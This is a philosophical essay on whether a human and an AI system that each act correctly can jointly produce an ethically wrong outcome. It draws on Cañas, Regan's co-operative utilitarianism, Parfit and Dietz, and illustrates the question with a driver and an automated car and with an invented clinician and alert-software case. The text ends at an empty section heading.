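# Why individually correct actions by humans and AI can produce ethically wrong joint outcomes

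## The claim, and what "correct", "joint" and "wrong" mean in it

When a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system work on the same task, the result depends on what each does and on how well their actions fit together. Most work on the ethics of AI concerns the system alone: what engineers should build, for what purpose and within what limits. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* (Cañas, 2022) considers the person and the system together. José Cañas works in human factors, the study of how people and machines perform together, and his recurring example is a car that a human driver and an AI system drive jointly. If the car hits a pedestrian, the driver or the system may have done something reprehensible, such as ignoring a traffic light, or the driver may have mistakenly expected the system to stop the car and so done nothing.

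Cañas claims that individually ethical actions can together have ethically incorrect consequences. He concludes that we should analyse the ethics of the collaboration rather than each agent's actions separately. That conclusion rests on several premises, each of which needs its own test, but first we need to clarify the terms.

His own description of the crash shows why. He assumes that neither participant's action was morally negative by itself, yet he also writes that the driver may "act incorrectly because of this misinterpretation". Both statements can be true only if "correct" has more than one sense.

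### Three senses of "correct"

Moral philosophers have long distinguished what is right given the facts from what is right given what the agent believes. Holly Smith's *Subjective Rightness* (2010) illustrates the difference with a security guard, Tom, after an aeroplane has hit a skyscraper. Tom believes the lifts will fail, so he sends the office workers down the stairs. The lifts keep running, but the stairs take too long and the workers die when the building collapses. Tom's instruction was wrong given the facts but right given what he reasonably believed. Another guard, Joan, also expects the lifts to fail, and sends her ex-husband's firm into them out of spite. Everyone in the firm survives, so her instruction was right given the facts, though very wrong given what she believed.

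An act is *objectively right* if it is what the agent ought to do given all the morally relevant facts. In joint work, those facts include what the partner actually does. An act is *subjectively right* if it is what the agent ought to do given what the agent has reason to believe at the time. Joint work also requires a third sense: an act is *role-correct* if it follows the rules, training or specification for that agent's part. People can make each participant role-correct in isolation, and Cañas thinks they do this too often. Engineers try to make a car's system follow ethical criteria without considering what the driver might do, and driving teachers train drivers without considering how the engineers designed the system.

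Cañas gives few details of the crash, so the ones here are hypothetical. The car shows a symbol on the dashboard when its sensors detect a pedestrian. By day it then brakes, but at night its specification leaves braking to the driver. The driver has used the system only by day, was never warned about the difference, and learned from an instructor to keep off the pedals while the system is on. One night the symbol appears, the driver waits, and the car does not slow down. The first row below describes this driver, and the other rows change details of the case.

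| What the driver does | Objectively right? | Subjectively right? | Role-correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, because the car has always braked at this symbol. It does not brake. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waits out of indifference, with good reason to think that the car will not brake. It brakes after all. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notices that the car is not slowing, and brakes against the instructor's rule. | Yes | Yes | No |

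Whether the driver in the crash acted correctly depends on what "correct" means. Objectively, the driver should have braked, because the car was not going to stop. The case fits Cañas's thesis only if "correct" means subjectively right or role-correct.

Some theorists prefer to use fewer senses of "correct". Smith reports that G. E. Moore settled on calling the act with the best consequences right and considering mistaken beliefs only when assigning blame. In Moore's terms, the driver acted wrongly but blamelessly, so the crash is not a case in which everyone acted correctly. Others keep only the sense that depends on the agent's beliefs, and for them the driver did the right thing.

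Smith uses an example to argue against dropping the subjective sense. A guard called Pete thinks that the lifts have an 80 per cent chance of failing, and that people who take the stairs have a 50 per cent chance of not getting out in time. He sends the workers down the stairs, and they die. Pete is not to blame, because he chose the route he thought gave them the better chance. His excuse cannot be that he believed his instruction was objectively right, because he did not know which route would save them. Drivers who supervise automated cars are often in Pete's position, because they are not certain what the car will do next.

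The phrase "has reason to believe" also excludes beliefs that come from carelessness. *Ignorance and Blame* (Miller, 2019) describes two people who put arsenic in a guest's tea, thinking it is sugar. The first is blameless because somebody secretly swapped the sugar for arsenic. The second is to blame for keeping arsenic and sugar in unlabelled jars on the same shelf. A driver whose car had braked at every earlier symbol resembles the first person. A driver who ignored a clear warning about night driving is closer to the second, and this driver's inaction would not be subjectively right.

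### Applying "correct" to an AI system

Cañas applies "ethically correct" to the car's actions as well as the driver's. This may seem to treat the car as a moral agent, which is disputed. *Moral zombies*, which argues that algorithms are not moral agents, ties moral agency to self-governance, responsiveness to reasons and being answerable to others. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require much less. As *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* summarises their view, software that is interactive, autonomous and adaptive counts as an agent, and as a moral agent because it can cause good or evil.

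Cañas's thesis does not depend on who is right about this. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes criteria for judging large language models in morally weighty roles while assuming outright that such models have no moral agency. The first criterion, "moral concordance", is the extent to which a system's observable behaviour consistently fits widely accepted moral principles and norms. An evaluator can check this without deciding whether the system understands anything. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, calls this property "moral conformity", which means acting in accord with norms, as opposed to having a morality of one's own. Lu points out that automated cars tend to avoid running people over, but that this is no evidence of moral intentions because the cars are following rules that programmers supplied. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly holds that people can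 require a machine's behaviour to conform to human norms without granting the machine the moral status or responsibility of a human being.

Calling the car's output correct therefore means comparing it with a standard. Two of the three standards apply directly to the car. Engineers can check whether the output met the specification, and anyone who knows the facts can ask whether braking would have been the right output, given that the driver was about to do nothing. The third, subjective rightness, applies by analogy, if we ask which output was best given the sensor data and predictions the system had. Blame does not carry over to the car in the same way. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior (2025)* allows that a machine can violate moral norms with or without moral agency, and treats blame as a further judgment.

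### Bad outcomes, wrongs, wrong acts and blame

"Ethically incorrect" is at least as ambiguous as "correct". The pedestrian's injury is a bad outcome, and it would be equally bad if a falling branch had caused it. Saying that somebody *wronged* the pedestrian makes a further claim. Slavny (2025) explains in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims* that a person who has been wronged can usually demand something of the wrongdoer, such as an explanation, an apology or compensation.

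Slavny's examples distinguish harming someone from wronging them. Ali sets off an explosion in a remote quarry where nobody passes, and puts up no fence. A freak storm blows in a paraglider, Cat, and the blast injures Cat. Ali has harmed Cat without wronging them. Now suppose hikers often cross the quarry, so Ali ought to have fenced it for their sake. Slavny holds that Ali then wrongs Cat, even though no one could have foreseen a paraglider. Many legal and moral theorists disagree, because they think a wrong of this kind requires fault toward the person who suffers it.

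An act can also be wrong without the agent being to blame for it. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, separates these two judgments. Someone who acts wrongly but has a good excuse, as Tom did on the stairs, is not to blame. Johann Frick, in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, separates questions about the act and the agent from questions about the victim. Two drivers, Lara and Ursula, are equally drunk, and each has a 2 per cent chance of killing someone. Lara gets home safely and Ursula runs over a child. Frick sees no difference in how well they behaved, but the actual outcome matters a great deal to whether anyone has been wronged and how seriously.

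Cañas's thesis becomes a different claim with each of these notions:

- *Correct acts can jointly produce a bad outcome.* This is hard to deny, since innocent acts cause accidents all the time.
- *Correct acts can jointly wrong someone.* This is more contentious. Slavny and his opponents both accept that negligent harming, at least, involves fault on somebody's part. If the driver and the car each did everything that they should, the pedestrian has either suffered a misfortune or has a complaint against someone else, perhaps the designer.
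- *Correct acts can add up to a wrong joint act.* This presupposes that "wrong" can apply to what two agents do together, over and above what each of them does.
- *Someone can be to blame even though every act was correct.* If "correct" means subjectively right, this conflicts with a principle that Smith finds natural, that an action is blameworthy only if it is subjectively wrong.

Cañas uses more than one of these, writing of incorrect consequences, a morally negative action by the whole system, and a morally reprehensible event. He is more careful with the terms for responsibility, partly because Spanish has one word, *responsabilidad*, for three English ones. As he uses the terms, accountability is the ability to explain one's conduct, responsibility is a duty to answer for it, and liability is the corresponding legal obligation. He is interested mainly in accountability, somewhat in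 responsibility, and not in liability.

### Starting from the agent or from whoever is affected

Cañas takes the framework for his thesis from Floridi's *Faultless responsibility* (2016). Floridi writes about what he calls distributed moral actions, which are good or evil results of interactions among people and programs, where each interaction is morally neutral by itself. The overuse of a common pasture is a familiar example. He thinks ethicists overlook such results because they concentrate on what agents intend, and intentions do not add up the way causes do. If Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*. Anyone who treats intention as a condition of moral evaluation then cannot morally evaluate *C*.

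Floridi answers by evaluating what happens to the "patient", which in this literature means the person, group or thing that an action affects. He says an evaluation can start from the agent, the action or the patient, which he compares to the cook, the cooking and the cooked. To show that the patient's condition is enough for an ethical assessment, he describes a toy system that has the same logic as a vending machine, with four possible states and three possible inputs. If one state is defined as evil, two as neutral and one as good, an observer who sees only the changes of state can tell whether the system has ended up better or worse off, without knowing who supplied the inputs or why.

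Cañas reduces the three starting points to two. Under *agent-oriented ethics*, an investigator of the crash examines the driver and the AI system one at a time, assuming that a morally negative action by one or both caused the accident. Under *patient-oriented ethics*, the investigator begins with the injured pedestrian and works backwards. In this second approach, Cañas has the investigator assume that the individual actions were not morally negative and look for the fault in how the two agents interacted. In the misreading case, he finds it in the bad design of that interaction. Because the method assumes that the driver's and the car's actions were not morally negative, it cannot provide evidence that this is true.

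Cañas also departs from Floridi by starting with ethically correct acts instead of neutral ones, which affects the thesis. Floridi mentions good acts that combine into evil only in a footnote, where he sets them aside because he thinks his account of responsibility extends to them easily. Cañas also writes of the responsibilities of the car and driver as a whole, whereas Floridi assigns responsibility to the individual agents and not to their network.

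### Acting in parallel, collaborating, sharing control and forming a group agent

The pedestrian's injury is a *joint outcome*, meaning that the driver's and the system's conduct produced it together and neither's would have produced it alone. If either had braked, the pedestrian would not have been hurt. Agents who produce a joint outcome can be related in quite different ways. *Collective Responsibility and Acting Together* (Blomberg and Hindriks, 2020) starts with two strangers who happen to walk side by side. They act in parallel, even if each watches the other to avoid a bump, which Blomberg and Hindriks call strategic interaction. Two friends on a walk together are not merely acting in parallel, because each treats the other as a partner in a single activity.

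Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Blomberg and Hindriks explain partnership through a *shared intention*. Each person intends that they act together, by way of both their intentions and through plans that fit together. People who are not partners in this sense can still be responsible for a result they produce together. For example, two robbers might separately stake out the same bank, one for the money behind the counter and the other for the customers' jewellery. Neither could succeed alone. Each notices the other, works out the other's plan and counts on it, and they strike at the same moment without speaking to each other. They have no shared intention, but Blomberg and Hindriks hold both of them responsible for the whole result.

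An AI system fits Bratman's account badly. Anna Strasser and Michael Wilby argue in *The AI-Stance* (2023) that such a system may be expert at choosing means, but its ends come from its designer or user and it cannot reconsider them. They still think that some work with machines is more than tool use, and propose a minimal form of joint action in which only the human partner has full agency. *Collaboration* between a person and an AI system is best understood in this modest sense, as the agents, their acts and the arrangement that links them: who does which task, what signals pass between them, who monitors whom, and whose command takes priority. Cañas thinks that partners in a collaboration supervise each other, and that without this supervision neither shares responsibility for what the other does.

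*Shared control* is a narrower relation in which a human and an automatic system both act on the same machine or decision, at once or in turn. A driver and a lane-keeping system share control of the steering, while a driver and a route planner collaborate on a journey without sharing control, because only the driver steers.

A *group agent* is an organised group that others can treat as an agent in its own right because it makes its own decisions. The company that built the car may be a group agent, but the driver and the car are not, at least as Cañas describes them, because they have no procedure for making decisions as a pair. Bratman's account shows that even full human partnership does not require a group agent, so we can describe what the driver and the car did together without treating the pair as a third agent.

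## When each does what is best given what the other does

The driver in the night-time crash acted objectively wrongly because of an excusable mistake, so a critic of Cañas can say that the crash needs no new kind of evaluation. Cañas's thesis would be better supported if two participants could both act objectively rightly, with no mistake about each other, and still do worse than they could have. Philosophers have discussed such cases since the 1960s, and Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) is a book-length study of them.

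Regan begins with act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act available to the agent. He leaves open which consequences count as good. The test is objective, and other people's behaviour counts as part of the agent's circumstances.

Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence what the other does. The numbers give the value of the resulting state of the world:

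| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose neither pushes, so the result is worth 6. Whiff's only alternative was to push, which would have lowered the value to 0 because Poof did not push. Whiff therefore did the best he could given what Poof did, and so did Poof given what Whiff did. Yet if both had pushed, the result would have been worth 10.

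If both push, each again does the best he can given what the other does. Both can therefore act rightly whether the result is worth 10 or 6, which is why Regan calls act-utilitarianism "indeterminate".

The reverse inference does hold, because neither agent can improve on the best joint result by changing only his own act. When both push, for example, the result is 10, and no other combination does better. An investigator who finds that either agent failed the individual test therefore knows that the pair fell short of the best result, but can't tell whether they fell short if both passed.

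Woodard (2003), in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, explains that the individual test leaves out the comparison between 10 and 6. Whiff compares the two outcomes in one column, holding Poof's act fixed, and Poof compares the two outcomes in one row, holding Whiff's fixed. The 10 and the 6 are diagonally opposite, so comparing them means comparing patterns of behaviour in which both acts differ. Neither agent does this when he asks only about his own act.

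### Attempts to rescue the individual test

Many readers find it obvious that Whiff and Poof should both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended act-utilitarianism by arguing that rational, well-meaning people who understand their situation will choose the acts that lead to the best joint outcome. Regan agrees that they should obviously both push but denies that this follows from act-utilitarianism. If Poof does not push, for whatever reason, the theory requires Whiff not to push either.

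Another defence is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so the theory must require the same act from both, and the best act for both is pushing. Regan answers with a case in which the outcome is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. The two are still in identical positions, but they achieve the best result only if one pushes and the other doesn't.

An agreement doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose Whiff and Poof agree beforehand to push. If Poof then breaks the agreement, Whiff does best to break it too, so both pass the individual test when both break it. An agreement can help by changing what each expects the other to do, but expectations affect what is subjectively right, and Regan's test is objective.

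### What each has reason to expect

Let *p* be the probability, on Whiff's evidence, that Poof will push. The expected value of pushing is 10*p*, because pushing achieves nothing if Poof does not push. The expected value of not pushing is 6(1 − *p*). Pushing is better when 10*p* > 6(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.375.

If Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, pushing has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has an expected value of 3, so he should push. Regan points out that this good result depends on the numbers. If Whiff's pushing alone were worth 5 instead of 0, and each still thought the other equally likely to do either, Whiff would push and Poof would not, producing a value of 5.

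The threshold also depends on the stakes. *What We Together Ought to Do* (Dietz 2016) describes a version with a million lives in danger. If both people choose one option, they save everyone. If both choose the other, they save a hundred, and if they choose differently, everyone dies. Each should aim to save the million unless the chance that the other will do so is below about 1 in 10,000. A catastrophic mismatch raises the threshold. If a lone push in Regan's table were worth −1,000, pushing would be the better bet only if the probability that the other pushes were above 0.499.

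Derek Parfit thought that people would usually solve such problems in practice. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argues that each person can predict that the other will aim for the best outcome, because it stands out. He takes this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who called such options *salient*. The salient option need not be the best one. Parfit imagines two rescuers who cannot communicate and have three possible meeting places. They save nine people if they meet at one of them, ten if they meet at either of the others, and nobody if they miss each other. Both should go to the place where they would save nine, because it is the only one that differs from the other two.

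Parfit admits that this can fail. A credible joker might tell each person that the other will choose the second-best option. Each then has good reason to choose it too, so both choices are subjectively right. Because both people do choose it, both choices are also objectively right. Unlike the driver in the crash, who had a false belief about the car, these two people have true beliefs about each other and still miss the best outcome.

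Sound advice can have the same effect as the joker. Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, describes Henry, a graduate who wants to do as much good as possible. An organisation advises him to earn money and give it to effective charities. Political reform would be immensely valuable, it says, but is unlikely to succeed because it needs many people. His equally able and committed peers get the same advice. When they all follow it, reform loses the people who would have given it a good chance. Hayward concludes that rational altruists have two diverging kinds of moral reason, and that the better kind for Henry to follow depends on which kind the others follow.

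### Individual oughts and joint oughts

The same structure appears in more ordinary settings than the button case. In *What Are We to Do?*, Mellor and Shea discuss Slice and Patch, a case they credit to David Estlund. A patient will die painlessly without a simple operation, in which Dr Slice must cut and Dr Patch must close the wound. If only one acts, the patient will die in agony. Each surgeon knows that the other is going to play golf instead.

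Slice ought not to cut, because Patch will not be there to close the wound. Patch ought not to attempt his part either. Even so, it seems that Slice and Patch together ought to operate. In Regan's table, survival corresponds to 10, a painless death to 6, and an agonising death to 0.

Their other main case, Lonely Grandmother, is the reverse. Amy and Brad's grandmother lives in a nursing home that rarely allows visits, and next Saturday is a visiting day. Each knows that the other has booked a day at a spa and will not come. Their grandmother has dementia, and two visitors on one day would upset and confuse her, leaving her worse off than if nobody came. Each ought to visit, since the other will not, but it is false that Amy and Brad ought both to visit.

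Mellor and Shea explain these differences with a joint ought, a claim about what several agents together ought to do. What an agent ought to do depends on which options it has and how good they are. The options and their value can both change when two agents are considered together instead of one alone.

Roughly, a person has an option if she can intend it and would succeed if she did. Two people have a joint option if they can each intend their parts and would succeed if they both did. Mellor and Shea imagine two contrary rowers, each of whom stops rowing whenever the other tries to move the boat forward. Neither has the option of rowing it forward, because the other would stop, but they have that option jointly, because they would succeed if they both intended to do it.

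Two people may also each have an option that they do not have together. Suppose two prisoners hear that one of them may leave, but that if both try, the jailer will keep both. Both are content and plan to stay. Each could leave, because the other would stay, but they could not both leave. So it may be true that each ought to leave, even though they cannot be jointly required to.

The surgeons' case differs in another way. Their joint options are just the combinations of what each can do alone, but an individual option can have a different outcome from a joint option that includes it. If Slice cut, Patch would still be playing golf, so the patient would die in agony. If she cut and Patch closed the wound, the patient would survive. Cutting is thus Slice's worst option and part of the pair's best one. As Mellor and Shea note, this does not require act-utilitarianism, only that outcomes play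 some part in determining what people ought to do.

The surgeons' case supports Cañas more strongly than the case of Amy and Brad. The surgeons can both do what they individually ought to do, and the patient still dies. Amy ought to visit only because Brad will not, so if he does go, she loses her reason for going. If they both visit, both visits are objectively wrong, though both could be subjectively right if each had good but mistaken grounds for expecting the other to stay away.

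As Mellor and Shea understand it, a joint ought applies to the two people, not to a group agent made up of them, and does not require a shared intention. Whether an ought can exist without a single agent to obey it is disputed. In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson accept such obligations only for people who can each view the situation from the group's perspective and deliberate about what they ought to do together.

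### Harms that no one person could have prevented

Whiff and Poof are easy to confuse with people whose contributions make no difference, or too little difference to notice. What separates the cases is what would have happened if one person, or everyone, had acted differently:

| Case as it happened | One person alone acts differently | Everyone acts differently |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Whiff nor Poof pushes | Worse | Better |
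| Two people shoot a victim, and either shot would have killed | No change | Better |
| Many torturers each add an unnoticeable amount of pain | Slightly better, or no change | Much better |
| Neither Amy nor Brad visits | Better | Worse |

Parfit pictures these differences as a landscape in which higher ground means a better outcome. When neither pushes, Whiff and Poof are on a lower peak, where a step by either one alone leads downhill. The two gunmen are in a flat valley, where a step by either one alone leads neither up nor down. Each person alone can move only along a row or a column, like a rook in chess, so they can move diagonally only by acting together.

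The harm the gunmen do is *overdetermined*, because either shot is enough to cause it. Judged by its consequences, neither shot is objectively wrong, since the victim would have died anyway. But if neither gunman knows about the other, both shots are subjectively wrong, because each gunman has every reason to think he is killing someone. Even if each expects the other to fire, holding fire cannot make things worse, and it saves the victim if the other also holds fire. Someone who cares about outcomes should therefore hold fire if there is any chance that the other will too. Slice has no such safe choice, because starting the operation alone would cause agony.

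The two kinds of case differ only slightly. Parfit gives the example of voting when too few others vote to secure the right result. If voting takes no effort, one more vote is harmless. If it takes a little effort, each additional vote makes the outcome slightly worse unless enough others join in. No voter can then improve the outcome alone, though enough of them voting together could.

Parfit's best-known example of tiny contributions is the harmless torturers. The New Statesman version has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turned one victim's switch many times and caused severe pain. Now each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but by the end of the day the victims suffer as much as before. If a day's torture takes a thousand turns, each torturer still causes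 a thousand turns, spread over a thousand people.

Whether each torturer's act is wrong, considered alone, depends on whether pain can get worse without the victim noticing. Parfit thinks it can. If so, each torturer acts wrongly because he adds a large amount of pain in total. People who think an unnoticeable increase is no increase must explain the wrong another way, perhaps by appealing to what the torturers do together.

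Parfit defends his answer with the story of a torturer's nephew, who visits on a holiday and can press the button once. Many people think that this single press would be harmless. Parfit then supposes that the machines are already half primed, as they would be on an ordinary day after half the torturers had pressed their buttons. The uncle says that lightning primed them. The nephew acts alone if this is true and with others if it is false, but the victims feel the same either way. Parfit concludes that the moral objection to pressing is also the same, and that it is an objection to the single act. If he is right, the torturers example does not support Cañas, because every torturer acts wrongly.

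### Regan's remedy

Regan thinks a good theory should be what he calls *adaptable*. The people who follow it, however many there are, should together produce the best result they can, given how everyone else behaves. Act-utilitarianism fails this test when neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. A theory that required each person to do his part in the best overall pattern of action would also fail, because Whiff would have to push even when Poof would not, and the result would be 0.

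Regan proves that no theory can be adaptable if it requires only outward acts, such as pushing a button. The table shows that people who follow such a theory can do worse than they could have. Suppose neither pushes. If both acts satisfy the theory, its followers produce 6 when they could have produced 10. If one of the acts, say Whiff's, does not satisfy it, the theory must require Whiff to push when Poof does not. If Whiff obeys, the result is 0, when not pushing would have produced 6.

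His own theory, *co-operative utilitarianism*, therefore also makes demands on attitudes and beliefs. Each agent ought to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating, to produce the best consequences possible given what the others do. Regan describes this in five steps:

1. Be ready to take part in a joint effort to produce the best result.
2. Work out which other people are willing and well enough informed to take part.
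3. Find out what everyone else is doing, or would do in response.
4. Identify the best plan for the co-operators, given that behaviour.
5. Do one's own part in the plan.

If Poof selfishly refuses to push, Whiff finds nobody to co-operate with, so he does not push either. In that case Whiff has satisfied Regan's theory, but Poof has not. If neither pushes because neither was willing to co-operate, neither has satisfied it. Regan traces the bad result to a fault in individuals after all, either in their willingness to co-operate or in their beliefs.

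Regan counts people as co-operating only if they share an aim, understand the situation and know that their partners do too. Suppose Whiff and Poof are both selfish, and both wrongly think that pushing serves their own interests. They will both push and get 10, but they will not have co-operated. Requiring this knowledge could lead to an endless regress, in which Whiff must know that Poof knows that Whiff knows, and so on. Regan replies that a few correct beliefs of this kind are enough, as long as nobody has a false belief further along the chain.

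The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) prompted a practical objection to the theory. Suppose the buttons work only for a moment, and identifying a willing partner takes longer. Co-operative utilitarians would never push, while act-utilitarians might get lucky. The blogger replies that following the theory requires a true belief about the partner, which need not come from a long inquiry, but concedes that a variant of the objection may succeed. Parfit complains that the theory is extremely complicated and cannot fully explain how the agents co-operate.

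### Parfit's simpler reply

Parfit thinks Regan may be trying to solve a problem that act-utilitarianism doesn't have. When I ask what I should do, your act is part of my circumstances, so act-utilitarianism correctly implies that I should do what is best given your act. When I ask what *we* should do, your act is no longer fixed. A utilitarian who wants to criticise Whiff and Poof can therefore add the claim that we act rightly if we produce the best outcome we could. On this view, if neither pushes, each acts rightly but together they act wrongly.

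Parfit argues that this is not a contradiction, though it can sound like one, because a group can have some properties that its members lack. If each of us is old, we cannot together be young, but if each of us is weak, we may together be strong. He thinks acting wrongly can work like strength, so we may together act wrongly even if each of us acts rightly.

Parfit also denies that the added claim implies any blame. A utilitarian may say that Hitler's parents acted objectively wrongly in having a child, meaning only that it would have been wrong if they had known what would follow. In the same sense, Whiff and Poof together can act wrongly while each is blameless. Parfit holds that only individuals deserve blame, so if each person is blameless, the group is too. *Non-distributive blameworthiness* (2009) contradicts him, arguing that acts can be blameworthy together when none is blameworthy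 alone.

The added claim about groups is also not meant to guide anyone's choice. Individuals make the decisions, and each needs to know what is subjectively right for them to do. Parfit adds that if it makes no sense to treat a group as a moral agent, utilitarians can drop the claim without losing anything.

This withdrew a claim he had made in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that ignoring the effects of what we together do is a mistake in moral mathematics. In the 1988 draft he writes that "the mistake was mine", and that we never need to appeal to these effects. In the book he had suggested that each gunman acted wrongly because the two together did. In the draft he thinks that, in the objective sense, only the two together acted wrongly. He still sees a practical use in thinking about groups, since a driver with a faulty exhaust may find it easier to care about pollution by thinking of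 the harm that all such drivers do.

Parfit's position is compatible with Cañas's claim that correct acts can add up to a wrong joint act. On Parfit's view, however, this claim does not imply that anyone deserves blame or should act differently.

### What Jackson and Dietz add

The philosopher Frank Jackson, whose *Group morality* (1987) influenced Parfit's draft, objects to treating such outcomes as mere misfortunes. He thinks it is evident that in his examples, unlike in a flood, "something wrong is *done*".

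Dietz concludes that Whiff and Poof, as a group, have a reason to produce the best outcome, after rejecting other explanations of the sense that they should not both settle for second best. One is that each ought to aim for the best outcome whatever happens, but that leads to disaster when the other does not. They may have been at fault earlier for failing to suggest a better plan, but if both were stubborn, a suggestion would have changed nothing. Their stubbornness may reveal bad character, but Dietz thinks they also make the wrong choice. It is also not enough to say that a better outcome would have been a good thing, as we might say that there ought to be less misery, because Whiff and Poof can control the outcome if they act together.

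Dietz argues similarly about two people who shoot a victim when either shot alone would have killed. In a contrasting case, someone's body already makes enough of a chemical to cause painful symptoms, and their favourite food contains more of it. Eating the food makes the person feel no worse, and Dietz finds it very implausible that this overdetermined harm makes it wrong to offer the food. He thinks the gunmen do something seriously wrong because together they kill someone. This is consistent with Parfit's story about the lightning, because on Parfit's view the nephew's press adds a little pain, while the food adds none.

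Dietz argues that even if a group ought to do something, it doesn't follow that each member ought to do his or her part, because a lone contribution can be pointless or disastrous. Woodard claims only that a person can have *some* reason to contribute even when nobody else will. One of his examples is George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them, which others will do equally well if he refuses. Woodard thinks George has a reason to refuse because refusing is his part in the best thing all the chemists could do.

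Dietz tests Woodard's claim on the case with a million lives. If my reason to do my part when the other person will not is only a thousandth as strong as our joint reason to save everyone, it has a strength of 1,000. My reason to save the hundred people I could save alone has a strength of only 100, so I would have to let them die and save nobody. Woodard could limit the strength of such reasons, but Dietz thinks any particular limit would be arbitrary.

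Jackson's own principle applies only to group acts that take place. If such an act is right, each part of it is right. Dietz finds this too strong as well. Suppose you and I are about to rescue two strangers, and I learn that my child is in danger. I may have a stronger reason to save my child, even if we as a group ought to save the strangers. So Dietz proposes that if we have a reason to do something together, and we will do it if I do my part, then I have a reason to do my part, which other reasons can outweigh.

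Even this reason often doesn't change what I ought to do. If a life depends on my contribution, I already have a reason to save it, and Dietz argues that I should not count the same life twice. If someone will be saved whatever I do, the rescue gives me no reason to choose one act over another. He concludes that our shared reasons to do good may never change what each of us ought to do, at least when the others are willing to agree to a change of plan.

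Another philosopher, Julia Nefsky, doubts that criticism of a group is a moral claim if no member had reason to act differently. Dietz replies that what groups ought to do matters in itself, and that people who look for the best joint plan will do better than those who only try to respond well to each other. He also thinks some of a group's reasons give its members reasons. If we agree to shoot someone and you will fire, our shared reason not to kill gives me a reason not to shoot, even though my shot would not hasten the death.

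### An invented case: a clinician and an alert system

In this invented hospital case, a drug is safe at a standard dose. A higher dose works better, provided that the clinician first checks the patient's kidney results and alert software checks later blood results against narrower limits than usual. The clinician chooses the dose and the software selects its limits before either has access to the other's choice.

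| | Software uses narrow limits | Software uses usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician checks and raises the dose** | Patient recovers quickly: 10 | Drug builds up without an alert: 0 |
| **Clinician keeps the standard dose** | False alarms stop the treatment: 0 | Patient recovers slowly: 6 |

The manufacturer has programmed the software to use narrow limits only if it calculates from its records a chance above 37.5 per cent that the clinician will raise the dose. The hospital likewise tells clinicians to raise the dose only if the chance of narrow limits is above 37.5 per cent. The software calculates a 20 per cent chance of a higher dose, so narrow limits have an expected value of 2 and the usual limits 4.8. The clinician has seen narrow limits on one shift in ten, so raising the dose has an expected value of 1 and the standard dose 5.4. The patient gets the standard dose with the usual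 limits.

The clinician's choice is subjectively right on the evidence and role-correct, and unlike the driver's waiting, it is also objectively right given the software's setting. The software's output meets the same three standards, though subjective rightness applies to it by analogy. Both predictions are fairly close, and every shift that ends this way adds evidence for making the same choices again. An auditor who checked the clinician and the software separately would find no error in either, although the patient could have recovered faster.

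Dietz's argument does not automatically apply to this pair, because it concerns people who can make a sincere agreement and trust each other to keep it. The auditor can still compare the outcomes worth 10 and 6 without deciding whether the clinician and the software jointly ought to have done better. The hospital or the manufacturer could have removed both outcomes worth 0 by providing a single control that changed the dose and the limits together.

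## When one partner misreads the other

The clinician and the alert software in the hospital case predicted each other fairly well but still missed the best outcome. The driver in the night-time crash wrongly predicted what the car would do, and Cañas is mainly concerned with this kind of failure. He argues that each collaborator must pay attention to what the other is doing and interpret it correctly. A person who fails at either may respond sensibly to something the partner is not doing.

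In such a failure, one partner acts, the other perceives the act, interprets it and responds accordingly, and the combined result harms someone else. In the crash, the mistake was in the interpretation. Waiting would have been right if the symbol had meant that the car was about to brake. The pedestrian took no part in the exchange and could not correct the mistake.

A machine can misread a person too. Cañas wants automatic systems to estimate a driver's state of mind, for example from facial expressions or pupil size. Pupils widen with emotional arousal, but they also widen in the dark, so a system that relied on them could mistake a calm driver at night for an alarmed one and adapt to the wrong state.

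Some misreadings arise because people and machines control the same activity differently. Cañas cites work by Kadar and colleagues, who studied three transport accidents. Drivers judge when to brake by how fast the image of the object ahead grows, whereas automatic systems calculate it from measurements of movement. A driver who expects the car to brake when a person would can misjudge it, even if each method is safe by itself. Cañas suggests either teaching people how the system behaves or designing it to behave as a person would.

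### Shared situation awareness, omission and commission

Human-factors researchers would call the driver's mistake a failure of *situation awareness*, which Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean and predicting what they will do next. The driver perceived the symbol and understood that someone was ahead, but wrongly predicted what the car would do.

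*Shared situation awareness* is the awareness of a situation that teammates have in common. Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, distinguish it from team situation awareness, which requires only that each member knows what their own job demands. In the crash, the car had the data it needed to display the symbol, and the driver knew the instructor's rule. Each could do its own part, but they had no shared understanding of who would brake.

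Cañas also uses a distinction that Linda Skitka and colleagues made around 2000. A person makes an *error of omission* by failing to respond to a problem that the automatic system did not detect or report. A person makes an *error of commission* by following the system's recommendation despite contrary information from another source. The driver in the crash made something like an error of omission, because the car signalled the pedestrian's presence but did not signal that it would leave the braking to the driver. A driver who followed the navigation system past a "road closed" sign would make an error of commission.

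Skitka and colleagues suggested that people make errors of omission because they become less vigilant, and errors of commission partly because they overrate the machine's judgement. An omission can be subjectively right if the person had no reason to look for the problem. An error of commission is harder to defend because the person had contrary information available, although a driver in heavy traffic may not have had time to weigh it.

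### Monitoring and false alarms

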